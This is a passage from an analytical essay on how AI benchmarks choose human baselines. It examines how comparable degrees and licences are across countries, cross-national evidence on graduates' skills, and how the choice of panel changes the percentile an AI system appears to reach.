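This uncertainty doesn't matter for Opus 5, but it would matter a great deal for a model that scored 45%. It also makes it less clear what kind of accountant the baseline represents. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one to score 55%. Mercor calls its participants junior, and 37% fits that, but the wider interval extends almost to 55%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends calculating in advance how many people a baseline needs. To estimate the average to within five points, Mercor would have needed about 100 accountants in the first case and about 25 in the second.

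Mercor has a commercial interest in striking results, which advertise the benchmarks and data it sells. But Barton is fairly careful about what the study shows. The task writers had set out to make models fail, but ended up testing close attention to files and instructions, which models are good at. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company. Barton says the results don't mean accountants are replaceable.

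The tasks were also simplified versions of those in Mercor's accounting benchmark. On the full versions, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, meeting 56.4% of the marking criteria, according to Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*. Mercor described this as just over half of the work a professional would complete. That description assumes a professional would score 100%, but Mercor's own accountants scored 37% on the simplified versions.

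## What a doctorate or licence certifies across borders

Mercor's accountants all held American licences, but SciPredict's panel came from more than five countries, and the study treats their doctorates as equivalent. Universities and governments also have to judge how foreign degrees compare with domestic ones, and European countries have had treaties on this since the 1950s.

### What doctoral examiners assess

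A doctorate certifies that its holder produced original research and that examiners accepted it. QAA's *Characteristics Statement Doctoral Degree* (2020), a guide from the agency that advises on British university standards, describes how this works in the United Kingdom. The candidate submits a thesis and defends it in an oral exam, the viva, usually before at least two examiners, one of them from outside the university. The viva takes place in private and is partly meant to check that the candidate wrote the thesis.

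Most examiners want original work that a peer-reviewed journal could publish, although only parts of the thesis may have to reach that standard. A mathematics thesis can be short, while one in a more discursive subject may run to 100,000 words. A minority of candidates fail outright. Others have to revise the thesis, which can take up to a year. The degree certificate doesn't mention these revisions, and British doctorates carry no grade.

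A doctorate is good evidence that someone once completed a research project, but weaker evidence that they know the rest of the subject. Examiners expect deep knowledge of the field, but they plan their questions after reading the thesis, and universities choose them for their interest in its topic. A chemist could earn a doctorate on battery electrolytes without having answered a question about enzymes for years, and a chemistry benchmark may well include questions on both.

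The route to the degree varies by country. American doctoral students usually take a year or two of courses and pass qualifying exams before they concentrate on the dissertation, and they commonly finish in five to seven years. British programmes more often last three or four years, and most universities recommend courses in professional skills rather than requiring them. A Swedish doctorate nominally takes four years of full-time study, or 240 credits, and ends with an appointed opponent questioning the candidate in public. QAA notes that at public defences in continental Europe, the candidate's family may be in the audience and the outcome is usually known beforehand. German universities generally grade their doctorates, with *summa cum laude* as the top grade. Many Chinese universities have required candidates to publish journal papers before graduating.

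These differences could raise or lower a benchmark score. A new American PhD holder has probably passed exams across much of the subject more recently than a British one, which should help on a test like GPQA. The British graduate may have spent a larger share of the doctorate on research, which should help with designing an experiment.

Doctorates vary within a country too. Some British universities award a PhD for papers the candidate published before registering, without any formal course of study. Professional doctorates, such as those in education or clinical psychology, combine teaching with research on the candidate's own practice, and a few have no oral exam. QAA says there are no nationally agreed definitions of doctoral titles, and warns against generalising about doctoral candidates' experiences. The same title can also mean different things in different countries. In Britain an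 MD is a research doctorate, usually for people who are already doctors, but in the United States it is the degree students earn at medical school.

### How authorities recognise a foreign degree

Credential recognition in Europe is based on the Council of Europe's *Convention on the Recognition of Qualifications concerning Higher Education* (1997), known as the Lisbon Recognition Convention. More than 50 states have ratified it, according to the Council of Europe. Each has a national information centre, called an ENIC-NARIC, that advises on foreign degrees. Some centres also decide whether to recognise a degree, but when a graduate applies for a course, the university usually decides.

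Nuffic's *The European Recognition Manual for Higher Education Institutions* (2025), which centres in 15 countries wrote for admissions officers, sets out the procedure. The officer checks that the institution has accreditation and that the document is genuine, which excludes diploma mills and forgeries, and finds out what the applicant wants to use the degree for. Then the officer examines five elements of the qualification:

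| Element | What the officer looks at |
|---|---|
| Level | Bachelor's, master's or doctorate, and whether it gives access to further study at home |
| Workload | Credits or years, read in the context of the country's own system |
| Quality | Whether a competent body has accredited the institution or programme |
| Profile | Academic or professional, broad or specialised |
| Learning outcomes | What graduates of the programme should know and be able to do |

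Learning outcomes describe what the programme expects of its graduates, so they don't measure an applicant's skill. The officer takes them from the programme's documents or, if the documents don't state any, can reconstruct them from the other four elements. The applicant doesn't have to answer any questions about the subject.

The officer must recognise the degree unless there is a "substantial difference" between it and the corresponding domestic one. Nuffic defines this as a difference so significant that it would most likely prevent the applicant from succeeding in the studies or research they want recognition for. The university has to prove that the difference exists, and cannot refuse recognition merely because it is unsure about parts of the programme.

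This rule allows some large differences. One master's degree may require 60 credits, or a year of full-time study, and another 120, but under the manual, officers should not automatically treat this difference as substantial. The official student workload for an academic year also varies by up to 40% among the countries of the Bologna Process, which has made European degrees more alike in structure. A refusal requires a clearer difference. In one of the manual's examples, an applicant for a research master's has an ordinary bachelor's degree in chemistry that lacks the research training of an honours degree and would not qualify them for a similar master's at home.

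The manual also advises against using university rankings. Most of them favour research over teaching, they have no direct link to what an individual graduate learned, and they leave out at least 97% of the world's institutions. These are good reasons, but they lead officers to treat accredited universities as equally good unless the country's own authorities distinguish between them.

Nuffic recommends converting grades between systems by their distribution, which compares students' ranks within their own programmes. In its example, the top mark in one system, 30 (with or without honours), makes up 21.3% of all grades awarded and the top mark in another, 1, makes up 20%, so a 30 converts to a 1. If students in the first programme were on average one standard deviation more able, with the same spread, someone at the 80th percentile of the second would be at only about the 44th percentile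 of the first. The conversion would still give the top fifth of each programme the same grade.

All of this is deliberate. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on the Recognition of Qualifications* (1997) says that the aim is to recognise documented skills "without recourse to repetition of assessment, examination and testing". Graduates would move far less if they had to retake their final exams in each new country. Older treaties assumed that national systems were essentially equivalent, but the report says this assumption was "losing ground" as more countries joined. It also notes that degrees of the same level vary in quality between institutions. Authorities used to compare foreign degrees course by course, but now they mostly accept that degrees differ and ask whether the difference matters for the applicant's plans.

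Recognition gives the holder access to further study on the same conditions as domestic graduates, the right to use an academic title, or both. It may also help the holder find a job, subject to national law. UNESCO's *Global Convention on the Recognition of Qualifications concerning Higher Education* (2019), in force since March 2023, extends much the same rules beyond Europe. Its definition of a substantial difference also covers differences that would prevent the applicant from succeeding in a job. But a state can satisfy either convention by assessing the foreign degree instead of formally recognising it.

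The European Qualifications Framework sorts qualifications into eight levels so that countries can compare them, and doctorates are at the highest, level 8. According to Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, someone at this level has knowledge "at the most advanced frontier of a field" and the skills to extend or redefine what is already known. The framework has no scale within level 8, so it can't distinguish a barely adequate doctorate from a brilliant one.

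### Licences that depend on a test

The Lisbon Convention doesn't cover admission to regulated professions such as medicine. Within the European Union, a separate law, Directive 2005/36/EC, requires member states to accept each other's basic medical degrees if the training meets common minimums, including five years and 5,500 hours. Recognition still depends on comparing programmes, so a doctor who trained in Romania can register in France without sitting a French medical exam, although the authorities may check the doctor's French.

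The United States also tests the individual doctor. Before starting hospital training there, a graduate of a foreign medical school must pass the first two steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which cover basic science and clinical knowledge. Students at American MD schools take the same exams. In the examination programme's published results for 2022 and 2023, roughly nine in ten first-time candidates from American and Canadian MD schools passed Step 1, compared with a little under three-quarters of those from schools in other countries.

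These pass rates don't measure how good the world's doctors are, because foreign-trained candidates choose to take the exam. They may be among the more ambitious graduates of their schools, and some are Americans who studied medicine abroad. But many take the exam in a second language, and American schools prepare their students for it.

A common exam also doesn't make everyone who passes equally good. Suppose that 90% of one group and 75% of another pass, and that scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. The pass mark is then 1.28 standard deviations (SD) below the first group's average and 0.67 SD below the second's, so the averages are about 0.6 SD apart. Among those who pass, the gap is still about 0.4 SD. The exam narrows the gap by removing more low scorers from the second group, but it doesn't change differences above the pass mark.

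Still, a minimum helps anyone recruiting baseliners. Doctors who passed the American exam have all met the same written standard, wherever they trained. PhD holders from the same mix of countries share no such standard, since each wrote a different thesis for different examiners. But passing an exam in basic science doesn't show that a doctor can diagnose the difficult cases in Microsoft's benchmark.

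### The OECD's attempt to test graduates

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has used its PISA tests to compare 15-year-olds across borders since 2000. In 2006 it proposed a similar test for university students, the Assessment of Higher Education Learning Outcomes (AHELO). AHELO was meant to measure what students near the end of a bachelor's degree knew and could do, whatever their institution or language.

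The OECD's *Assessment of Higher Education Learning Outcomes Feasibility Study Report* (2013) describes a trial in which about 23,000 students at 249 institutions in 17 countries and regions took tests in 2012. Economics, engineering and generic skills each had a separate test, which combined multiple-choice questions with questions that required written answers. Experts from different countries found it easier than expected to agree on what an economics or engineering graduate should know. They did not agree on what generic skills graduates should have, partly because the organisers had adapted an existing American test before working out what it should measure.

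Recruitment was difficult, and AI evaluators face similar problems. National managers looked for ten volunteer institutions for each test. Only about three-quarters of the institutions could provide a proper list of students to sample from, and response rates varied widely. Organisers offered cash, vouchers, prize draws and food, but these seem to have made little difference.

In the second volume of its report, the OECD concludes that valid and reliable tests across countries, languages and cultures are feasible. The evidence in that volume is more mixed, because many questions did not work as expected in some countries or languages. A common problem is that a question is harder for students in one country than for equally able students elsewhere, perhaps because of its translation or an unfamiliar example. The statisticians could drop a faulty question for one country and keep it for others,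 but students in different countries are then no longer tested on quite the same questions.

The economics and engineering tests were too hard, and a large share of the written answers scored zero. The project's technical advisers thought the written tasks in generic skills were too "American". Engineering was the only subject in which students who reported doing well at university also tended to do well on the test. This could be because the other tests were flawed, or because grades in those subjects measure something else. The chapter with the favourable conclusion opens with a disclaimer that the OECD's own analysts lacked some of the information they needed to replicate the results, and that the OECD would not endorse the conclusions that rested on missing statistics.

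The technical advisers were more positive than this list suggests. They praised the quality of the new tests and how the online testing worked, and blamed many of the faults on too little money and time. Ontario took part, and its higher education agency, HEQCO, was less impressed. HEQCO (2020) says that the institutions and jurisdictions were unrepresentative, and that the tests could not give individual students reliable feedback. AHELO was never meant to produce individual results, and most students answered only some of the questions, so it could not have certified individual graduates even if it had gone ahead.

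### Why no full study followed

Before the trial began, universities and other critics expected governments to turn the results into a ranking or use them to allocate funding, whatever the OECD intended. They doubted that a standard test could fairly compare institutions with very different students and missions, and feared that universities would all start teaching to it. Some questioned whether generic skills mean anything apart from a subject.

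The OECD's Ahelo project ended in 2015. Times Higher Education's *England will not take part in OECD's 'Pisa for universities'* reports that in July England declined to join a full study, preferring to develop its own measures of how much students learn. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, then confirmed that the study would not launch for the time being. In Times Higher Education's *Ahelo will fail to launch, says OECD director*, he says that four or five countries were really keen, naming Norway, Finland and China, and that he would have gone ahead if a country like the UK had joined them. ACA, an association for academic cooperation, had said the study needed the support of eight to ten OECD countries, and China is not an OECD member.

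Schleicher also said resistance was very high, "particularly from elite institutions". An academic who had worked on the plans went further, accusing an "established oligopoly" of universities of trying to keep new information about education from coming out, according to Times Higher Education's *World's university 'oligopoly' accused of blocking OECD bid to judge learning quality* (2015). The accusation is probably at least partly right, since a university with a high reputation has little to gain from such a test and could lose a good deal. But the critics' objections would be reasonable even from a university with nothing to lose, and the trial had not gone smoothly enough to answer them.

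Some of the work continued on a smaller scale. A later OECD report brings together test results from six countries, some nationwide and others from only a few institutions. These results are useful for studying how much graduates differ, but they are far from a common measure for degrees.

### Are doctorates more alike than other degrees?

A graduate with a doctorate from an accredited university can expect dozens of countries to recognise it as a doctorate, so "PhD holder" is a fairly consistent legal category. It is a much less consistent measure of skill, because universities judge theses one at a time, recognition authorities compare programmes, and neither measures graduates on a common scale.

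The best argument that doctorates are comparable across countries is that research has international standards, even if teaching doesn't. Physicists in Brazil and Germany read the same journals and submit papers to the same referees, who don't lower their standards for particular countries. British universities sometimes appoint external examiners from abroad, who bring standards from their own countries. Undergraduates mostly learn from local lecturers and sit local exams, so the standards of their degrees can vary more. AHELO tested students finishing bachelor's degrees, so its difficulties are weak evidence about doctorates.

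This is persuasive for research skills, particularly in subjects with a single international literature, but less so for law or education, where much of the research concerns one country's institutions. Even in physics, a shared standard for passing sets only a minimum, like the pass mark of a medical exam. The average doctorate could be well above that minimum in one department and only just above it in another.

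The argument also depends on what the benchmark tests. Tasks such as TasteVal's, where people choose experiments and interpret the results, rely on training that doctorates have in common. GPQA and similar tests rely more on general knowledge of a science, much of which comes from undergraduate and master's courses. Those courses differ between countries, so a panel of PhD holders from several countries will have been taught different things.

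## How much skill differs among people with the same qualification

Under recognition rules, two accredited degrees of the same level count as equal unless a university can show a substantial difference between them, but the people who hold them may not be equally skilled. A few researchers have tried to compare their skills by giving people who graduated in different countries the same exam, or by comparing what they earn in the same labour market. Most of the direct tests cover students finishing a bachelor's degree, or general skills such as reading. There is less evidence on people with doctorates, and most of it is indirect.

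### Computer science students in four countries

In *Computer Science Skills Across China, India, Russia, and the United States* (2019), Prashant Loyalka and colleagues compared final-year computer science students. The World Bank's *Who Trains the Best Computer Scientists?*, written by members of the team, describes the sampling. The researchers identified programmes in China, India and Russia with course requirements similar to American ones, and took nationally representative samples of elite and ordinary institutions. They then picked departments or classes at random within those institutions and tested every final-year student in them.

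The students took a two-hour exam from ETS, an American testing organisation, on subjects such as programming, algorithms and software engineering. For the United States, the team used scores that ETS already had. The numbers of students come from Stanford News' *Computer science college seniors in U.S. outperform peers* (2019) and the numbers of institutions from the HSE Institute of Education's *Researchers Measure Undergraduate Grasp of Computer Science*:

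| Country | Institutions | Students |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 229 | 6,847 |
| China | 36 | 678 |
| Russia | 34 | 551 |
| India | 15 | 364 |

The Americans scored 0.76 to 0.88 standard deviations (SD) higher than the students in the other three countries, whose averages were too close to tell apart. The average American did better than about 80% of the students tested elsewhere. If the gap is 0.8 SD and scores are equally spread in both countries, a randomly chosen Chinese student would still outscore a randomly chosen American more than a quarter of the time.

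The type of institution mattered about as much as the country. Students at elite institutions in China, India and Russia scored about the same as American students overall, while students at elite American institutions scored about 0.85 SD higher than those at elite institutions elsewhere. The average student at an elite American university is therefore roughly 1.7 SD above the average Chinese student, or around the 95th percentile of Chinese students. A panel description would list both as having a bachelor's degree in computer science.

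The presence of foreign students at American universities doesn't explain the gap. The gap remained when the team counted only the roughly 89% of the American sample who named English alone as their best language.

Translation is a more plausible problem, since the Chinese and Russian students took the exam in their own languages. But the Indian students took it untranslated and scored about the same as both groups. A bad translation would have had to lower the Chinese and Russian scores by about as much as other disadvantages lowered the Indian scores, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

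Motivation is harder to rule out. American departments use this exam to assess their programmes, so their students may have prepared for it or had more reason to try, whereas students elsewhere took it for a research project. The exam also comes from an American organisation. The team chose foreign programmes for their similarity to American ones, but a Russian programme that taught more mathematics and less software engineering might still produce good computer scientists who lose marks on this exam. Differences in motivation and curriculum could explain part of a gap of 0.8 SD, but they are a weaker explanation for the equally large gap between elite and ordinary institutions within China, India and Russia, where everyone took the exam for the same project.

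### What students gain at university

Graduates with similar skills may have started university at very different levels. *STEM Student Learning across Countries* (Loyalka, Liu and Chirikov, 2021) describes tests of more than 30,000 science and engineering undergraduates in China, India and Russia, and also includes data on critical thinking in the United States.

Chinese and American students began university with similar critical-thinking skills, far ahead of Indian and Russian students. By the end of their degrees, the American students had improved, while students in the other three countries had made no progress or got worse. Chinese students also began with the best mathematics and physics scores, but over the next two years those scores stayed flat or fell. Indian students improved in both subjects and Russian students improved in mathematics, so China's lead narrowed considerably.

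Elite universities in China, India and Russia admitted better students than ordinary universities did, but the elite universities' students did not gain more. The higher scores of elite graduates in those countries therefore seem to come mostly from admissions. The source of the higher scores matters to a prospective student, but much less to someone recruiting baseliners, who needs to know how good people are now.

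A lack of incentive to study may explain China's results. In Times Higher Education's *Many science courses ‘fail to improve critical thinking’*, Loyalka said most students were "virtually guaranteed to pass their classes". Some of the decline could also reflect a loss of interest in the test itself. An engineering student who has used mathematics for two years would not usually be worse at it than a new student, but could easily be less willing to spend an hour on questions that don't count. Either way, entrance standards are a poor guide to what final-year students can do.

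### Reading and numeracy among graduates

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills covers many more countries, though it tests general skills instead of an academic subject. In 2023 it tested adults in 31 countries and economies, scoring literacy on a scale from 0 to 500, with a standard deviation of 55 points. The survey's "tertiary-educated" adults may have completed anything from a short course after secondary school to a doctorate.

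According to the OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults*, tertiary-educated adults averaged 283 points in literacy across OECD countries, ranging from 249 in Chile to 314 in Finland. The difference between Chile and Finland is about 1.2 standard deviations. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that Finns who had stopped after upper secondary school averaged 288. That is higher than the average for tertiary-educated adults in 19 of the 31 countries and economies.

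Graduates within the same country also differ a great deal. On average, 13% of tertiary-educated adults scored below 226 points in literacy and have trouble with long texts that contain some distracting information, while 60% scored 276 or more and can interpret and evaluate complex texts. In numeracy, people with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics averaged 304 points, against 285 for other graduates, or about a third of a standard deviation more.

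Skills also change after graduation, and a degree certificate does not reflect those changes. Tertiary-educated people who were 45 to 54 in the survey's first round, about a decade earlier, scored 20 points lower as a group in 2023. Those who had been 25 to 34 scored 12 points lower. The exact figures are uncertain because the OECD changed parts of the survey between rounds.

The survey has two weaknesses as a guide to experts. It has few very hard questions, so it measures differences among the best readers poorly, and people with doctorates are probably concentrated in that group. It also tests immigrants in a language they may not use at home. Among tertiary-educated adults, immigrants who spoke another language at home scored 41 points below people born in the country to native-born parents.

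Language is unlikely to explain that whole gap. Across all education levels, immigrants who spoke the local language at home were 19 points behind, and those who didn't were 38 points behind. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about half of the larger gap would be due to language. They probably aren't, since people who speak the local language at home may have had more schooling in it. Still, an evaluator who gives an English-language test to an international panel should expect some baseliners to lose marks because of their English.

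### Earnings in a common labour market

In *The global distribution of college graduate quality* (2024), Paolo Martellini, Todd Schoellman and Jason Sockin compare graduates using pay and CVs from the website Glassdoor rather than tests. Glassdoor users report their own earnings in return for information about other people's. The data cover 2.2 million workers with bachelor's degrees from 2,873 institutions in 48 countries.

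An engineer in Germany earns more than an engineer in India partly because of where the job is. To separate the worker's skill from the effect of the country, the economists look at people who have worked in more than one. Their working paper, Martellini, Schoellman and Sockin (2021), *Alma Mater Matters*, writes a worker's pay as

log(pay) = country effect + average quality of the college's graduates + individual ability

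When someone moves abroad, the college and the person stay the same, so the change in pay measures the difference between the countries.

Suppose graduates in a poorer country earn $20,000 on average, adjusted for prices, and graduates in a richer one earn $60,000. Graduates who moved from the poorer country to the richer one earned $30,000 before moving and $75,000 after, or 2.5 times as much. With the same increase, the average graduate from the poorer country would earn $50,000 in the richer one. The richer country's graduates earn 20% more than that, and the economists would attribute the difference to skill.

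Using this method, they find that graduates from a country at the 95th percentile of income earn 52% more in the same labour market than graduates from one at the 5th. The institution again matters about as much as the country. Graduates of the world's 20 highest-ranked universities earn 60% more than graduates of unranked ones. China and India have some colleges whose graduates are among the best paid anywhere, while Brazil, Egypt and Nigeria have almost none above the bottom quarter of American colleges.

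The estimated country gap depends on the method's assumptions. One is that skills are worth the same everywhere, although a lawyer who moves abroad may lose much of the value of a law degree. The economists checked this with people who moved in opposite directions between the same countries. If skills lost value abroad, people moving to richer countries would gain less and people moving to poorer ones would lose more. The economists found no such loss on balance. Changing other assumptions had more effect, and the range they considered plausible for leading colleges would put the 52% gap between about 35% and 80%.

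### Is pay a measure of skill?

A more basic objection is that pay and skill are different things. *Comparing colleges—and their students—across the globe* (Horwich, 2022) describes an early version of the ranking in which Samuel Merritt University, which specialises in health care, was 15th, Stanford was 61st, and neither Oxford nor Cambridge was in the top 100. This may be a fair ranking of what graduates earn, but few people would use it to judge their skill in a field such as physics. Universities that train people for well-paid technical jobs have an advantage, and technology workers are overrepresented on Glassdoor.

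Employers may also pay for a college's famous name. Martellini and his co-authors counter that graduates of the same college earn more if they had better grades. That shows employers reward something besides the name, but not that they ignore it. Better evidence for a difference in skill is that colleges with well-paid graduates also produce more patent holders and Nobel laureates, though admission to a famous college could help a career in science too.

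The people who use Glassdoor may not be typical either. The working paper compares average pay on the site with independent data in ten countries. The figures agree closely for the United States, Britain and India, but Glassdoor's is 32% higher for Poland, 36% higher for Italy and about twice as high for China. The Chinese check covered only three colleges and 155 graduates. If its result is typical, the pay of China's top graduates looks high partly because of who uses the site. The error would make poorer countries look better than they are, so the true gap between rich and poor countries could be larger than 52%.

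*Higher Education Quality, Income and Innovation* (Lee and Lee, 2025) builds another international measure from the relationship between graduates' earnings and features of their universities, such as staff numbers and rankings. This measure may help where few graduates report their pay, but it still has the problem that a university's graduates can be highly skilled and badly paid.

### Who emigrates

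In the example above, the people who moved had earned 50% more than their fellow graduates before they left. The economists find the same for graduates who leave developing countries. After moving, the emigrants in the example earn $75,000, while local graduates earn $60,000. An employer in the richer country who had met only emigrants would conclude that the poorer country's universities were better, even though their average graduate would earn $50,000 in the richer country.

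Some countries attract more skilled graduates than others. Martellini, Schoellman and Sockin, writing for the LSE, report that immigrant graduates in the United States, Britain and Hong Kong earn about 25% more than local ones, while those in Denmark, Italy and Saudi Arabia earn less. *The selection of high skilled emigrants*, a study of German graduates, sets out a standard economic explanation, which is that able people gain most by moving to countries where pay is unequal, such as the United States, and less able people gain most by moving to more equal ones, such as Denmark. Immigration rules presumably matter too, as does language, since far more people have learnt English than Danish.

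A benchmark team in California that recruits Indian scientists living nearby will therefore probably get better scientists than the Indian average. SciPredict describes its panel by its members' countries of origin, but a panel described this way can cover a dozen countries and still consist entirely of people American universities admitted or hired.

### Doctors with the same training

Differences among professionals are easiest to see when they handle similar cases. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) studies radiologists, some of whom diagnose pneumonia much more often than others. As Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* explains, researchers have often attributed such differences to caution and recommended common guidelines.

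If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss fewer cases. Differences in skill can break this pattern. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. A skilled radiologist might diagnose it in 110 patients, including 47 of the 50. A less skilled one who was worried about missing cases might diagnose it in 190 and still catch only 42. The second radiologist would have more false alarms (148 compared with 63) and more missed cases (8 compared with 3).

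Chan and colleagues estimate that skill explains 39% of the variation in radiologists' diagnostic decisions. In their model, less skilled radiologists are right to diagnose pneumonia in more patients, because missing a case is worse than treating a healthy person. Requiring everyone to diagnose at the same rate would make these radiologists miss even more cases. Chan and colleagues also find that training does more good than uniform guidelines. All the radiologists were qualified to read X-rays, so a panel of "radiologists" could be good or bad depending on who was on it.

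Researchers often use clinical vignettes to compare doctors in different countries. Each doctor reads about an imaginary patient, says what they would ask, examine and prescribe, and gets a score based on accepted practice. Since every doctor sees the same patient, differences in scores can't come from some doctors having sicker patients. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Quality of Care in 6 Countries* (Peabody, DeMaria and colleagues, 2017) used vignettes in Eastern Europe and Central Asia and found wide variation within and between countries. Only 11% of the doctors scored above 80%, but their scores show that good care was possible even where money was short.

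The World Bank has run much larger vignette surveys in 11 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, and *The medical competence of health care providers in sub-Saharan Africa* analyses the answers of 16,127 health workers. In its introduction, the paper argues that a low national average may hide some excellent providers, and notes that even in the United States, the quality of care varies greatly among doctors with similar credentials.

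Vignettes measure knowledge better than behaviour. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* cites growing evidence that doctors do less for real patients than they say they would for imaginary ones. A doctor with fifty people in the waiting room may skip questions that the same doctor would remember in a test. *Clinical performance among recent graduates in nine low‐ and middle‐income countries* (Lewis, Roder‐DeWan and colleagues, 2019) instead uses observations of real consultations. These capture what doctors do, but each doctor sees different patients. Vignette scores overstate what doctors do in practice, but they are a closer comparison for an AI system that answers written cases, as in Microsoft's medical benchmark.

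### Foreign-trained doctors in American hospitals

Although medical training varies so much, a 2017 study by Tsugawa and colleagues found that patients of foreign-trained general internists in American hospitals did no worse than patients of those trained in the United States. *The association between medical education accreditation and the examination performance* reports that about a quarter of US doctors went to medical school outside the United States and Canada, so the result is not about a few exceptional people.

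The result doesn't apply to the world's medical schools in general either, because these doctors had decided to emigrate, passed American exams and won a hospital training post. *(Not) "Born in the USA"* (2005) reported that almost all states required foreign graduates to pass extra licensing exams and complete more years of postgraduate training than American graduates. The foreign-trained doctors therefore already had a good deal of American training when the researchers compared them.

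Selection alone could close a large gap in average skill. Suppose a country's medical graduates are on average 0.8 SD less skilled than American graduates, with the same spread, and only the more skilled half go on to practice in the United States. The top half of a normal distribution averages 0.8 SD above the mean of the whole, so those doctors would be as skilled on average as the American graduates, while their former classmates at home would be much less skilled.

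Patient outcomes are also an imprecise measure of a doctor's skill, because nurses, specialists and the hospital's routines all affect them. Doctors could differ in skill without the results showing it. On the other hand, *Engagement, not personal characteristics, was associated with the seriousness of regulatory adjudication* notes that foreign-trained doctors often work in deprived areas with heavier workloads and fewer resources. If the comparison did not fully adjust for that, it would have made them look worse than they are.

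The same paper examined disciplinary decisions about doctors in Britain and found that foreign-trained doctors did not receive more serious penalties. It also says that doctors worldwide "appear equally capable to practise", wherever they graduated. But the evidence it cites compares foreign and domestic graduates working in the same countries, so it shows only that foreign graduates whom a country has selected and licensed seem to be about as good as its own. That is a success for the licensing system, but no reason to treat all medical degrees as equal. The disciplinary data are weaker still, because they cover only doctors already referred to the regulator.

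Where the doctors on a panel trained probably matters little if they all hold American licences, because they have all passed a common selection. If an evaluator instead recruits doctors online in twenty countries and checks only that each has a medical degree, their performance could reflect the full differences between training systems.

### Differences within countries and between them

The OECD's figures show how much of the variation in skill lies between countries. The 31 national averages in literacy have an SD of about 17 points. Within a typical country, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of adults is 140 points, which corresponds to an SD of about 55. Variances are squared SDs, and they add up, so the share between countries is

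17² / (17² + 55²) = about 9%

The other 91% is variation among people in the same country. These figures cover all adults because the OECD does not publish the equivalent range for graduates in these reports. Every country has equal weight in the calculation.

The result is similar in computer science. If the American average is 0.82 SD above the averages of three other countries, which are equal, and all four countries are weighted equally, about 12% of the variance is between countries. Two random students from the same country differ by 1.13 SD on average, which is more than that 0.82 SD gap. The country where someone studied is therefore a weak guide to their skill.

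For a panel's average, though, the country matters much more than those percentages suggest, because differences between individuals mostly cancel out in a large group. If evaluators randomly choose 30 people from one country, the panel's average has a standard error of only 0.18 SD. But if that country's graduates average 0.8 SD below another's, recruiting more people from that country won't reduce the gap.

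From earnings data, the working paper estimates that the SD of graduate quality across US colleges is 0.15 on a logarithmic scale. Graduates of a college one SD above the average therefore earn about 35% more than graduates of a college one SD below it. This difference is about two-thirds of the gap between rich and poor countries. Recruiting everyone on a panel from one university could bias it about as badly as recruiting everyone from one country, and the mistake is easier to make because researchers often recruit from the university where they work.

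### From bachelor's graduates to PhD holders

The gaps among bachelor's graduates could be larger or smaller than those among people with doctorates, depending on how universities choose doctoral students. Suppose one country's graduates are on average 0.8 SD better than another's, with the same spread. If each country gives doctorates to its own best 16%, the gap between their doctorate holders is still 0.8 SD. If both instead accept only people at least one SD above the stronger country's average, the gap shrinks to about 0.13 SD, and the weaker country produces far fewer doctorates.

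Real doctoral admissions are somewhere in between. International journals and external examiners push towards a common standard, while national funding and the number of places push standards apart between countries. Universities also choose students for persistence and interest in a topic, and some of the most able graduates prefer to get a job. Many people take a first degree in one country and a doctorate in another, so even people with an "American PhD" can have had very different schooling.

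The working paper on earnings has some direct evidence about postgraduate degrees. It estimates how much more people earn if their university is in a given band of the world rankings than if it is unranked, with separate figures for where they took their first degree and where they took a postgraduate one:

| University's world rank | First degree | Postgraduate degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 56% more | 23% more |
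| 21–50 | 43% more | 10% more |
| 51–100 | 39% more | 6% more |
| 101–250 | 31% more | 3% more |
| 1001–2000 | 12% more | 4% more |

Outside the top 50 or so, earnings depend little on where someone took a postgraduate degree but heavily on where they took their first degree. The postgraduate result is weak evidence that PhDs from different universities are equal, because it combines doctorates with master's degrees, MBAs and law degrees, and doctorates are likely to be a small minority. The model also assumes that a first degree from a given college has the same effect on pay whether or not its holder went on to further study. And a scientist who stays at a university usually earns less than one who joins a bank, whichever of them is better at science.

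Even so, the table suggests that evaluators should report where baseliners earned their first degrees as well as their doctorates. On a test of general scientific knowledge such as GPQA, the first degree may predict their scores better than the doctorate.

AI evaluators test people with doctorates directly, but seldom in a way that allows a comparison between countries. SciPredict's scores, for example, can't show whether its seven Argentinians were better than its six Britons. With little extra work, evaluators could give every baseliner in a field the same short set of questions and publish the results by country and university. Once several studies had used the same questions, researchers could start to measure the spread in skill among PhD holders instead of guessing it from data on undergraduates.

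## How far the choice of baseline moves a capability claim

Comparing an AI system with a stronger or weaker human panel changes what evaluators can claim about the system, even if its answers stay the same. The size of the change depends on how far apart the panels' scores are and where the system's score falls between them.

### From a gap in skill to a percentile

Suppose scores in two groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the first group's average is d standard deviations above the second's. A system that matches the first group's average then scores higher than a fraction Φ(d) of the second group, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

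Computer science students in the United States outscored those in China, India and Russia by 0.76 to 0.88 SD, which gives a realistic value for d. Since Φ(0.76) is 0.78 and Φ(0.88) is 0.81, a system that matched the average American student would be at about the 78th to 81st percentile of students in the other three countries. A company could truthfully call the system average, by comparison with the American students, or say that it beats about four in five students, by comparison with the others. This only illustrates how much the choice of panel can matter, because no AI system took the exam for that study.

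For a system at any other percentile p of the stronger group, the formula becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of SDs above the average at which p lies. With d at 0.8, it gives:

| Percentile in the stronger group | Percentile in the weaker group |
|---|---|
| 10th | 32nd |
| 21st | 50th |
| 50th | 79th |
| 68th | 90th |
| 90th | 98th |
| 99th | 99.9th |

A system that scores between the two averages does better than most of one group and worse than most of the other. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the averages are 12 points apart. OpenAI's o1 scored between two expert baselines on GPQA Diamond, one of about 70% and the other of 81%.

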